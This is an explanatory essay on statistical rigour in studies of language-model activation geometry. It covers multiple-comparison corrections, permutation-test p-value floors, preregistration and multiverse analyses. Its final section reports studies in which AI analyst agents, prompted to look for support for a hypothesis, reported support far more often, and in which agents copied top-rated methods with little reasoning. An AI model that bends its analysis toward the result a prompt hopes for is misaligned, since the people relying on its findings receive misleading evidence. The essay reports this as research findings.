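Plotting five principal components two at a time gives ten planes per layer, or 320 plots over 32 layers. Seven weekdays have 6!/2 = 360 circular orders, so if the plots were independent, the chance that at least one showed calendar order by luck would be 1 − (359/360)³²⁰, or 59%. Twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 circular orders, so the same search would find them in calendar order by luck only about once in 62,000 tries.

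These figures assume that the analyst accepts only perfect order. If the analyst also accepts a ring in which two neighbouring days have traded places, the seven possible swaps mean that 8 of the 360 orders count, and the chance of a find rises from 59% to 99.9%. For months, the same allowance raises the chance to only about one in 4,800. Vaguer standards are worse still. Saturday and Sunday are adjacent in a third of all orders of the seven days, so an analyst who counts that as a find will often get one by chance.

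Correlation between layers, by contrast, lowers the chance of a find. If the 32 layers fell into eight blocks of four, with identical plots within each block, there would be only 80 distinct plots and a 20% chance of a find. If all the layers looked the same, there would be ten distinct plots and a 2.7% chance. The average number of plots in calendar order is 0.89 in both cases, the same as for independent layers, because correlation only makes chance finds more likely to occur together.

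The published weekday circle doesn't depend on such a search, because the calendar order also appears in the full activation space. The 59% figure is more relevant when someone finds a ring in one plane at one layer of a new model.

### When no result could pass

Correcting for the search can also make a discovery impossible, because the corrected threshold can fall below the smallest p-value the test can produce. A label-permutation test shuffles the day names among the centroids, refits the circle, and counts the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the true names. Of the 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the names, fourteen (seven rotations, each in two directions) leave the fit of a circle unchanged. Even a perfect weekday circle therefore gets a p-value of 14/5,040, which is 1/360, or about 0.0028.

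Bonferroni correction over 32 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or 0.0016. Even a perfect weekday circle can't pass, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or 0.0028. An analyst could test at most 18 layers, since 0.05/18 is exactly 1/360. Holm fails too, because it starts with the same threshold as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg can work, because its threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 2 × 0.05/32, or 0.0031. Two layers with perfect circles would both be significant, and a circle at one layer usually persists at the next.

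Running more shuffles doesn't lower the floor on the p-value. Among 10,000 random shuffles, about 28 will reproduce the calendar circle exactly. A program that counts only shuffles that fit strictly better than the true names will leave out those 28 and may wrongly print a p-value of 0.0001.

A permutation test with K random shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(K + 1), because the true labelling counts as one of the arrangements. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* corrected 120 permutation tests with a threshold of 0.01/120, or about 0.00008. A test needs at least 11,999 shuffles to reach that threshold.

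The smallest possible p-value also depends on the shape. Reversing the order of the days is the only relabelling that leaves the fit of a straight, evenly spaced line unchanged, so the smallest p-value for a line is 2/5,040, or about 0.0004. An analyst who tests weekdays for lines and circles at 32 layers, with Bonferroni over the 32 layers for each shape, can therefore get a significant result for a line but never for a circle, whatever the activations are. Seven clusters that are all the same distance apart fit equally well under every relabelling, so their p-value is always 1.

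Tarone's correction, which *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* describes, uses such floors. A test that can't reach the threshold can't produce a false positive, so the correction doesn't need to count it, as *CALDERA*, a paper on bacterial genetics, also explains. Suppose an analyst tests both weekdays and months at 32 layers. Bonferroni over all 64 tests would set the threshold at 0.0008. Tarone's correction leaves the weekday tests out of the count, which raises the threshold for months to 0.0016, but the weekday tests still can't reach significance.

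An analyst can at least report the smallest p-value a test can produce. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shuffled the labels of three groups of posts. Only six labellings were possible, so the p-value could not be below 1/6. The paper reports this minimum alongside its result, so readers can see that a large p-value was close to guaranteed.

### Giving luck the same search

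A better remedy for the weekdays is to repeat the whole search with shuffled names and see how well it does:

1. Search every layer and plane with the true day names, and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the names once, and use the same shuffled names at every layer and in every plane.
3. Repeat the whole search and record its best score.
4. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of runs, counting the true one, whose best score is at least as high as the true best.

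This controls the family-wise error rate because, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a family contains a false positive exactly when its largest score passes the threshold. That method shuffles complete brain images, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring points. Using one shuffle for all layers of a network likewise preserves the dependence between layers, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many independent tests 32 similar layers amount to.

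For weekdays, an analyst can try all 360 orders, which takes 360 × 320 = 115,200 small fits. If the best score for calendar order is higher than the best score for each of the other 359, the p-value is 0.0028. This p-value needs no further correction for layers or planes, because the analyst searched the same ones for every order. A circle can therefore pass this test even if it could never pass a Bonferroni correction.

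A yes-or-no score for whether the points are in order doesn't work, because with 320 independent plots, about 59% of the possible orders would appear in at least one plot. The scores also have to be comparable across the search. If the search includes a circular probe with six components, that probe fits every order perfectly, so the best R² and the p-value are both always 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method, which statisticians call maxT, to the search for the best-matching layers of two networks. In their simulations with pure noise, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores, but correcting the maximum itself removed the inflation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to compare vision and language models.

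Kumar and colleagues used it in a different search, for periodic structure in numbers. They compared the strength of the observed period with the strongest of all periods in shuffled data, then controlled the false discovery rate over their many combinations of model, layer and concept. Their test for a circle required a p-value of 0.01. Six values have only 60 circular orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.017, and a concept with six or fewer values could not pass.

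Brain imaging provides good evidence that shuffling controls false positives even when formulas fail to. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly split normal mice into two arbitrary groups and tested for differences in their brain activity, so any significant difference was a false positive. The target family-wise error rate was 5%. One standard formula gave 15% or 62%, depending on how the researchers applied it, while permutation tests met the target every time.

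Shuffling the labels corrects for the search only if the analyst reruns the whole analysis on each shuffle. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) predicted brain responses from language models, then refitted the predictions to shuffled responses. To save computation, it kept one setting of the fit at the value that had worked best with the true responses. Because that setting wasn't tuned again for each shuffle, the shuffled fits probably looked slightly worse than they would have in a full rerun. The harm may be small for one setting with a mild effect, but choosing the layer with the true labels and then shuffling only at that layer would be the same mistake on a larger scale.

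Even when the p-value for the best layer is valid, the corrected score may not be a good measure of effect size. Gröger and colleagues subtract a threshold, taken from the shuffled maxima, from the observed maximum and rescale the difference. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA, the similarity measure whose link to language ability weakened after this correction, has a higher chance level for layers whose activations spread over more directions. The threshold therefore tends to be set by the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best.

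For the LLaMA-1 models, this correction turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues corrected the score at the middle or last layer instead, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that it is still unclear whether large models converge in their overall geometry. This problem doesn't arise for a single model and a single question, such as whether the weekdays form a circle at any layer.

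### Three p-values of 0.031

Floors also appear in published results on activation geometry. Tiblias and colleagues gave models sentences with a starting date and a duration, and fitted a flat, two-dimensional shape to both. They then compared its score with the score for shuffled labels, where higher is better:

| Model | Layer | True labels | Shuffled labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20 | 2.173 | 0.469 | 0.031 |
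| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2 | 2.585 | 0.506 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 2 | 2.595 | 0.519 | 0.031 |

Three different models have the same p-value because 0.031 is 1/32. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon test, which in its paired form uses the differences between matched scores. If the labels had no effect, each score difference would be equally likely to favour the true or the shuffled labels. With five pairs there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs, and the true labels are ahead in every pair in only one of them. Tiblias and colleagues don't give the number of pairs for this comparison, but they used five-fold cross-validation for their other shuffled-label controls, and the smallest possible p-value for a one-sided test on five folds is 1/32. A two-sided test on six pairs would have the same minimum.

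On either reading, the true labels won every comparison in all three models. The p-value would be 0.031 whatever the margin in each fold, and no result could have made it lower. It would fail a Bonferroni correction for even two tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.025. All three models' p-values would remain significant under a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which compares the largest of them with 0.05.

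Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data, so the folds are not independent experiments and the 0.031 is only approximate.

The scores are much better evidence than the p-values. The gap for Llama is 1.70, and the standard errors of the two scores are only 0.114 and 0.020. The gaps for the other models are about 2.08. The table gives each model's best layer, and picking the best of a few dozen layers may have raised the true scores, but hardly by that much. The gaps are convincing evidence that these activations contain information about dates and durations, and readers can ignore the p-value of 0.031. Shuffling the labels 999 times and repeating the layer search each time would give a more informative p-value, which could be as low as 0.001.

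*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses brain scans of only four people, so the same limit applies. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a test of this kind across people could not have reached 0.05. The toolbox shuffles the stimulus labels instead, because there are many more stimuli than people.

### What belongs in the family

All these methods require the analyst to decide which tests belong to the same family, and that choice is also a researcher degree of freedom. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) used several families. One Holm correction covered 148 brain regions in three languages, or 444 comparisons, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00011 to be significant. Other Holm corrections covered only the three languages, separately for each panel of a figure, so the smallest p-value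 only had to be below 0.017. Both choices can be right, because the panels address different questions. But the strictest threshold is 148 times lower for one family than for the other, so an analyst who chooses the families after seeing the p-values can make many results significant that otherwise would not be.

A sensible rule is to correct together, as one family, all the tests that would have led to the same claim. If an analyst would have announced a weekday circle at any layer, in any plane and at either token position, the family includes the tests at all of them. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooling brain scans from many studies, similarly advises researchers to correct for the number of measurements and hypotheses as well as the number of brain locations. Weekdays and months can be separate families if the paper makes a separate claim about each. They belong together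 if the claim is that language models represent cyclic concepts on circles and either concept would have served as the example. An analyst who named one layer and one plane in advance has only one test and needs no correction.

Even after correction, a p-value from shuffled labels tests only whether the labels are related to the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its film-review example the easy case, because correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove the effect. In the harder cases, the effect is far larger than shuffled labels would give, but a network with random weights shows an effect of similar size. Correcting for the number of layers can't reveal this, so the analyst has to run the same search on the random network.

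The rerun can include only repeatable choices. If a person picked the ring by eye, a colleague can repeat that choice on shuffled data, though a program can't. The analyst prepares 19 datasets with shuffled day names, hides the real one among them, and asks the colleague to search all twenty and pick the most convincing ring. If the names carry no information, the colleague has a one in twenty chance of picking the real dataset.

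None of these methods can correct for choices that nobody recorded. Suppose an analyst tries four sets of prompts, corrects perfectly for 32 layers each time, and writes up the set that worked. If the four results are independent and there is no circle, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, although the paper reports a corrected 5%. The analyst could divide the significance threshold by four or rerun all four sets with shuffled labels, but only if they remember that there were four. If they would have written a fifth set had the first four failed, the family of tests has no definite size.

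## Does preregistration work for studies of activation geometry?

Correcting for multiple tests works only if the analyst knows how many tests were run. A preregistration settles this in advance with a dated record of the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules, made before anyone sees the outcome. In 2026, preregistered studies of network geometry reported results that contradicted their predictions, which is a good sign that the plans constrained the analysts. Plans help much less with explaining a result, though, and evidence from psychology suggests that unreviewed plans may change little.

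### What a plan for a shape claim must fix

A preregistered plan such as "We will test whether the months form a circle" leaves nearly every analysis choice open. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe how much such choices can change a result. With the same data and model specification, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variance in the number of reposts. Someone who had registered only "we will predict how far posts spread" could have published either result.

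Their template therefore has two parts. Researchers complete the first part before training a model. It covers the question, the outcome, the data split, the filters, the metrics and the baselines. They complete the second part before they access the test data.

A plan for a circle of months could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The centroids of the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. The claim does not cover points between months. |
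| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, base version, at a stated revision. Nobody on the team has looked at its activations for months. |
| Layer rule | Layer 7 of 28, the same relative depth as the layer chosen earlier in Llama-3.1-8B (8 of 32). No other layer counts. |
| Token | The last token of the month's name |
| Inputs | 20 new sentence templates, each with all 12 months, in an attached file. No exclusions. |
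| Components | All dimensions, after subtracting the mean |
| Rival shapes | An arch from January to December; similarity that fades exponentially with the time between months |
| Statistic | R² for predicting each month's centroid from a fit to the other eleven, with a 95% interval from resampling the templates |
| Threshold for success | The whole interval lies above 0.34, and the circle beats the arch in at least 95% of resamples |
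| Failure | The whole interval lies below 0.34, or the arch beats the circle in at least 95% of resamples |
| Inconclusive | Any other result |
| No verdict | A linear classifier trained on ten templates names fewer than 90% of the months correctly in the other ten |

The token line follows Feucht and colleagues, who found the circles for months and weekdays at the token that names the month or weekday. The claim covers only the centroids because Gupta and colleagues showed that a ring of centroids is only weak evidence about the gaps between them. A plan for arithmetic problems would also list related concepts in advance, as Kumar and colleagues did.

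The threshold of 0.34 is the highest score, calculated earlier, that exponentially fading similarity can produce with twelve months. The arch has two adjustable features, position in the year and its square, so it is as flexible as the circle. The two shapes should be easy to tell apart, because if the months formed a perfect circle, the circle would score 1 and the arch only 0.43. The arch scores lower because it badly misplaces January and December when they are left out. A failure would mean that the months' arrangement gives no reason to prefer a circle to one of the rivals, though the months could still be in order.

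Before registering the plan, the team should run the code on artificial data generated from each shape, and on the Llama activations they have already explored. Otherwise they could register a threshold that no real circle would reach.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, preregistered a prediction about curvature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Holonomy is the amount an arrow turns when someone carries it around a closed route without rotating it. On a flat floor, the arrow comes back pointing the way it started, but on a globe it may not. If someone starts on the equator with the arrow pointing north, walks to the North Pole, comes down a line of longitude 90° to the east, and returns along the equator, the arrow ends up pointing east. Dividing the turn by the enclosed area measures how curved the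 surface is.

Richards measured curvature by carrying a pair of vectors around tiny loops centred near activations at layer 12. Lengths and angles on each loop depend on how the next layer responds to small steps in each direction, so the curvature is a property of that layer's computation and not of activation space alone.

The prediction was that holonomy would be greatest in planes built from meaningful directions. Richards took these directions from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind the original search for the weekday circle. The entries in use at a given activation are its active features. The study compared three kinds of plane:

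- An active-feature plane contains the two active features with the greatest joint strength, apart from pairs that are nearly parallel.
- A mixed-feature plane contains one active feature and one inactive feature picked at random.
- A random plane contains two random directions.

Richards used 390 activations, or base points, each from the last token of a 64-token Wikipedia passage. An activation has a larger component in some planes than in others, which could affect holonomy regardless of what the directions mean. Richards therefore matched the planes on component size, at two sizes, which gave 390 × 3 × 2 = 2,340 measurements.

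The plan counted an effect as material only if it changed holonomy by at least 25%, which is 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. The sample was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The 95% confidence interval then determined the verdict:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Corroborated | The whole interval lies above +0.223 |
| Falsified | The whole interval lies below +0.223 |
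| Inconclusive | The interval includes +0.223 |
| Undefined | The planes cannot be matched in size |

Richards revised the plan once, because the sample-size calculation had used activations from before the layer, while the autoencoder's dictionary describes activations from after it. Richards found the mistake before collecting any experimental data, repeated the calculation on points reserved for that purpose, and froze the plan again. The public version history records both plans.

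The result was the opposite of the prediction. Active-feature planes had about a quarter less holonomy than mixed-feature planes, with a log contrast of −0.294 and an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Without a frozen plan, a researcher could easily have reported that meaningful planes are flatter as if that had been the original hypothesis.

But the verdict rule was not designed for a reversal, since an accurately measured effect of zero would also have counted as "falsified". The whole interval lies below zero, which is convincing evidence of a reversal. It is less certain that the reversal is material, because the interval includes the matching negative threshold of −0.223, a fall of 20%. Under a two-sided version of the same rule, the size of the reversal would have been inconclusive, although Richards describes the reduction as material. Plans for shape claims should therefore specify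 what happens if the effect is opposite to the prediction.

Richards also predicted that holonomy would be lowest in random planes, higher in mixed-feature planes and highest in active-feature planes. Activations extended much less far into the random planes than into the others, so there was no shared size at which to compare all three. The plan had a rule for this case, and Richards left the prediction undefined. Without that rule, an analyst could have extrapolated until some ordering appeared.

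### What the plan did not settle

The frozen comparison shows that the two kinds of plane differ, but not why. Active-feature planes contain two active features instead of one, and Richards chose those two for their strength. Either difference could reduce holonomy even if the features' meaning has no effect.

After the freeze, Richards checked how much the measurement distorts the arrows as it carries them around the loop. Differences in this distortion accounted for 40% of the variation in the holonomy gap between the two kinds of plane. The distance from each loop's centre to the original activation accounted for under 1%. Some of the 40% may be built in, because the overall distortion probably includes the rotation that the study was measuring. Stretching and shearing alone accounted for 14%, and a robust confidence interval for this relationship included zero. The cause of the reversal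 is still unknown, and Richards proposes a new experiment that matches the planes on strength, number of active features and distortion.

Richards planned to measure how unusual each loop's location was with a Mahalanobis distance, but this check could never have worked because it requires inverting the activations' covariance matrix. With 390 activations in 2,304 dimensions, that matrix has a rank of at most 389, so it has no inverse. The plan's fallback, distance to the nearest activations, is a weaker check. A trial run on random numbers would have exposed the problem before the freeze.

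A plan can also leave a control without a threshold. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli predicted that number representations would jump where the number of digits changes, at 10 and 100. The registered plan compared a smooth logarithmic model of distance with one that adds a fixed jump. The prediction would count as supported only if the jump model fitted better at half or more of the chosen layers in at least three of five models. It fitted better at every chosen layer in all five.

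The plan also predicted that adding a jump would not help at 15 or 150, where the number of digits stays the same. It didn't help at 15, but at 150 it improved the correlation slightly in every model, by 0.012 to 0.042. Cacioli calls this negligible and counts the prediction as upheld, which is reasonable compared with the improvements of 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. But an average improvement of 0.023 at 10 in one Llama model counted towards the main hypothesis. A minimum effect size like Richards's would have prevented this inconsistency.

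Four more of Cacioli's hypotheses depended on the models making mistakes when they compared numbers. The capable models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so all four hypotheses counted as not evaluable under a registered rule. A small pilot could have revealed this problem in time to redesign the tests. Cacioli also measured the models' confidence, which in five of the six models was higher for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the boundary, but under the rule this result did not make the hypotheses evaluable.

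### Labels and logged deviations

Most projects mix planned and unplanned analyses, and a reader needs to know which is which. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down. An appendix lists the analyses one by one, with the status and outcome of each. The main labels are:

- **Pre-registered.** Merin froze the thresholds before the run.
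- **Post hoc, rule before running.** The idea came later, but Merin wrote down how to interpret the result before seeing it.
- **Exploratory.** The code contained a decision rule, but there was no frozen plan.
- **Pilot.** Merin used the run to design a later study.

The second label is useful because it accurately describes a common situation. Writing down the rule stops the analyst from choosing an interpretation to suit the result, but the decision to run the analysis may still have depended on earlier results. The table also includes near misses. One model scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80, and Merin recorded the outcome as mixed. Another row shows that the frozen code required an accuracy of 0.90 instead of the registered 0.50, a discrepancy Merin corrected after the first run.

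Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied how language models grade explanations of autoencoder features and marked every post hoc result with a dagger. An appendix gives the preregistered rules with their outcomes, lists what was not preregistered, and records each deviation and when Chen made it. For instance, Chen switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic because a planned check needed more precision than 16 bits allow, and logged the change before reading any full result. Chen has not yet released the preregistration file, so readers can't compare it with the paper.

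In a finding about how much two models agree on which inputs are neighbours, Shi and colleagues label the part about sentence encoders as preregistered and the part about last-layer vision features as exploratory. They also report that results on trained networks contradicted several predictions that held in their simplified theoretical models.

### Looking before registering

Researchers running a clinical trial have to register it before they assign the first patient to a treatment. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that language research has no such clear cutoff. They imagine Hippocrates looking over ten wounded soldiers, noticing which of his two theories fits, and registering only that one. An analyst could likewise spend an afternoon looking through a model's activations and then register only the hypothesis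 that fits them.

A technical safeguard is to publish a hash of the plan, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a plan frozen this way on 26 October 2026. Every script also has a recorded hash, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches. But a hash can't show what researchers had already seen when they wrote the plan. In this case, they disclose that they already knew the results of two earlier studies, and their repository is not yet public.

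The better reply is to confirm the claim on a model or concept the team has not examined. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, used six plans for successive models. Each plan listed the test cases and the layers chosen from earlier data, and the team froze it before seeing any held-out result for that model. The team also used earlier results to set the thresholds in later plans. This is sensible, but lowering a threshold after a disappointing result would make the next test easier to pass, so readers should compare the thresholds across plans.

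A model released after the registration date is better still, since the date then proves that outsiders could not have inspected it.

Hofman and colleagues allow researchers to check for missing values and look at the range of each variable before registering, but not to examine how the variables relate to the outcome. Under this rule, a team studying how a model represents the months of the year could check how the model splits the month names into tokens, but could not plot the centroids.

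### Leaving room for discovery

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by looking through hundreds of clusters with no shape in mind, so they could not have preregistered it. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students away from such exploratory work. They suggest requiring it only where false findings could do serious harm, since other researchers can quickly correct mistakes in a field where experiments are easy to repeat.

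That last argument is weaker for activation geometry. Rerunning the same code on the same model would reproduce a lucky choice of layer or plane, so only a test on new material can expose it.

Chen's study shows how exploration and confirmation can work together. While exploring, Chen found a simple rule for judging whether marked words matched an explanation without using the explanation itself. The rule scored 0.905, where 0.5 is chance, but that score could have been too high because Chen had found the rule after seeing the data. Chen then froze the rule and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models that used the explanations. Only the second test needed a plan, and that plan could be short.

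### Freezing a bad measure

A plan can commit researchers to a measure that doesn't work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set numerical standards for claiming to understand a network. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering each component. The planned gradient-based method of prediction gave correlations of −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 in five trained networks.

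McCann replaced it with a method that scored above 0.9995 in all five. But this method's predictions equal the measured effect by mathematical identity, apart from a small numerical error, so no network could have failed. McCann acknowledges this and treats predictions from one network to another as the real test, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

Preregistration worked better for Merin because the plan included a positive control, a case where the right answer is known. The first test for computed values missed one that the model was about to write. Almost any function of the inputs was readable at that position, so the value the model had actually computed did not stand out. Merin designed a new test, set its threshold using 420 artificial datasets with no computed value, and froze it. The frozen test then passed controls in two new settings and gave no false positives in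 420 new artificial datasets, although it later gave one in another 270. Merin applied it to the open questions only after these checks.

Without a positive control, a failed prediction is hard to interpret. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether a probe could read information about an option that a model did not choose. The probe scored near chance on 293 pairs of cases, so the team recorded the hypothesis as not met and retired the test set. The information might have been absent, or the probe might have been too weak to find it. The team investigated that question in a separate study. In the plan for months above, the classifier is a partial control because it checks that the activations contain information about the months before anyone judges their shape.

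### Does preregistration change what researchers find?

Evidence from machine learning is limited. Hofman and colleagues asked researchers to use their preregistration template in a practice exercise and then interviewed them. Several researchers might have reported biased estimates of accuracy without the protocol. The study did not compare results with and without a plan.

Psychologists have made such comparisons. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, review the earlier ones and add their own. The table shows the share of results or hypotheses that came out positive:

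| Kind of preregistration | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports mixed with ordinary registrations (two comparisons) | 48% and 64% | 66% and 79% |
| Ordinary registrations, psychology | 69% | 68% |
| Reviewed public registrations, parapsychology | 16% | 47% |

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, recommend this format for natural language processing research. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that early criticism is especially valuable when experiments use expensive computing.

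The third row comes from *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were no less likely to report positive results, but their median sample was nearly twice as large (216 against 116), and they were more than twice as likely to justify the sample size with a power analysis. One of the mixed comparisons, *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found much smaller effects in preregistered work, with a median correlation of 0.16 against 0.36.

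Wiseman and Watt suggest that scrutiny explains the pattern. Their parapsychology registry reviews every plan for a confirmatory study, asks for changes to almost all, and never lets researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Ordinary registries mostly rely on researchers to monitor their own compliance. The explanation is plausible, but researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may already have been more careful. Results were also missing for 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies.

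*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) goes further and argues that preregistration is unnecessary when researchers report their work openly, because readers can then judge the methods directly. It concedes that a record of the original plan may help when reporting is incomplete. Incomplete reporting is likely to be common in activation geometry, since even fully published code doesn't show how many plots someone looked at before writing it.

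For a shape claim, then, review probably matters more than the time stamp. A reviewer who had seen Richards's plan could have noticed that 390 points were too few for the Mahalanobis distance and that its planned verdicts didn't cover a reversal. Readers also have to compare the finished paper with its plan. In medicine, where registration is long established, Wiseman and Watt note that about a third of registered trials publish a main outcome that differs from the registered one.

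## What is learned by running every reasonable analysis?

A preregistration commits a researcher to one analysis path, so readers can't tell whether another reasonable path would have given a different result. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs all the reasonable paths and reports every result. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name with an example from psychology.

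### One survey, 120 datasets

Durante and colleagues reported that single women were less religious when they were most fertile, while women in relationships were more religious at that time. Their first study, of 275 women, gave a p-value of 0.012. To get this number, they had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate when the next period would start, who counts as single and whom to exclude.

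Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for each choice, taking them from the original researchers' other papers where they could. These gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent because they use one estimate of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their fertility. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05.

In a second study, of 502 women, 88 of 210 paths (42%) were significant. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, so Steegen and colleagues printed every p-value in a grid arranged by analysis choice. Much of the disagreement between paths came from one survey question. Women could answer that they were "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. For social attitudes, the effect was almost always significant when these women counted as single and never when they counted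 as being in a relationship.

The grid therefore shows researchers what to fix. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the 120 paths to 40.

### Testing the whole set at once

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a formal test of the whole multiverse, which Steegen and colleagues had not offered. A specification curve plots the estimates from all paths that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The estimates appear in order of size, and marks underneath show which choices produced each one. For the test, the analyst summarizes all the paths in one number, such as how many are significant. Then, as in the earlier search with shuffled day names, the analyst shuffles the variable of interest many times and reruns every path each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme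 as the real one.

Simonsohn and colleagues tested a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people by running all 1,728 analyses they considered reasonable. The estimates ranged from about one fewer death to twelve more. Only 37 analyses gave significant results, and 425 of 500 shuffled datasets produced at least that many, so the p-value was 0.85.

Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but this was weak evidence for the prediction (p = 0.156). The paths use the same data, except that some leave out a few extreme storms, and many differ only slightly, so their estimates tend to have the same sign even when the names are random.

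The result of a well-known experiment on job applications held up much better. Employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often, and the difference was significant in 85 of 90 analysis paths (p < 0.002). All 90 estimates had the predicted sign, but even this agreement was not significant on its own (p = 0.125).

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In each of these examples, one group of researchers imagined what others might have done. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) instead gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions in which they could gain or lose. All but one of the teams had already published brain-imaging work.

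The teams tested nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a particular brain region to a feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. They had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each, using their usual methods. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, four of the 70 teams (5.7%) did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split. Someone who wanted a positive result for any of the nine hypotheses could have found at least four research teams whose methods produced it.

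The teams' results agreed more than their answers suggest. Each team also submitted a map of the strength of the evidence at every point in the brain, before applying a significance cutoff. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps, but teams within that group still gave opposite answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps and found support for four hypotheses, whereas a majority vote of the teams would have supported only one.

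One weakness of combining results is that a multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that at least four teams had used models that didn't properly separate the effect of gains from activity during the task as a whole, which reversed the pattern in their maps. These models were wrong, and averaging their results with those of sound analyses doesn't make them reasonable alternatives.

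Experts also overestimated how many teams would report each result. In betting markets, researchers who had analysed the data predicted an average of 60% of teams and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true average was below a third.

For activation geometry, the main lesson is to report a continuous score for every analysis, because labeling each result "circle" or "no circle" can make a small difference between two analyses look like a contradiction.

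### Analysts at ten dollars each

Few fields can recruit 70 teams, but AI agents can now do the analyses instead. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models from 2025. Each agent received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then made all the other choices itself. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and approved 67% of the runs.

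Even the approved analyses gave widely different results. For example, some found that people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely, and others found the opposite.

The researchers could also steer the results by changing the agents' prompt. They tried five versions, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged a search for supporting results. The share of agents that reported support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most skeptical one on the TV question, and 66 points higher on a question about AI coding tools. Most of the increase came from telling agents to look for support, while just calling the hypothesis plausible made little difference.

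The auditor rejected more than half the runs with prompts that asked for support, compared with under a quarter of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund, at a total cost of $1,558. One question was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. This choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in their answers.

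Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. After seeing the five top-rated reports, many agents switched methods, but with little sign of reasoning. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

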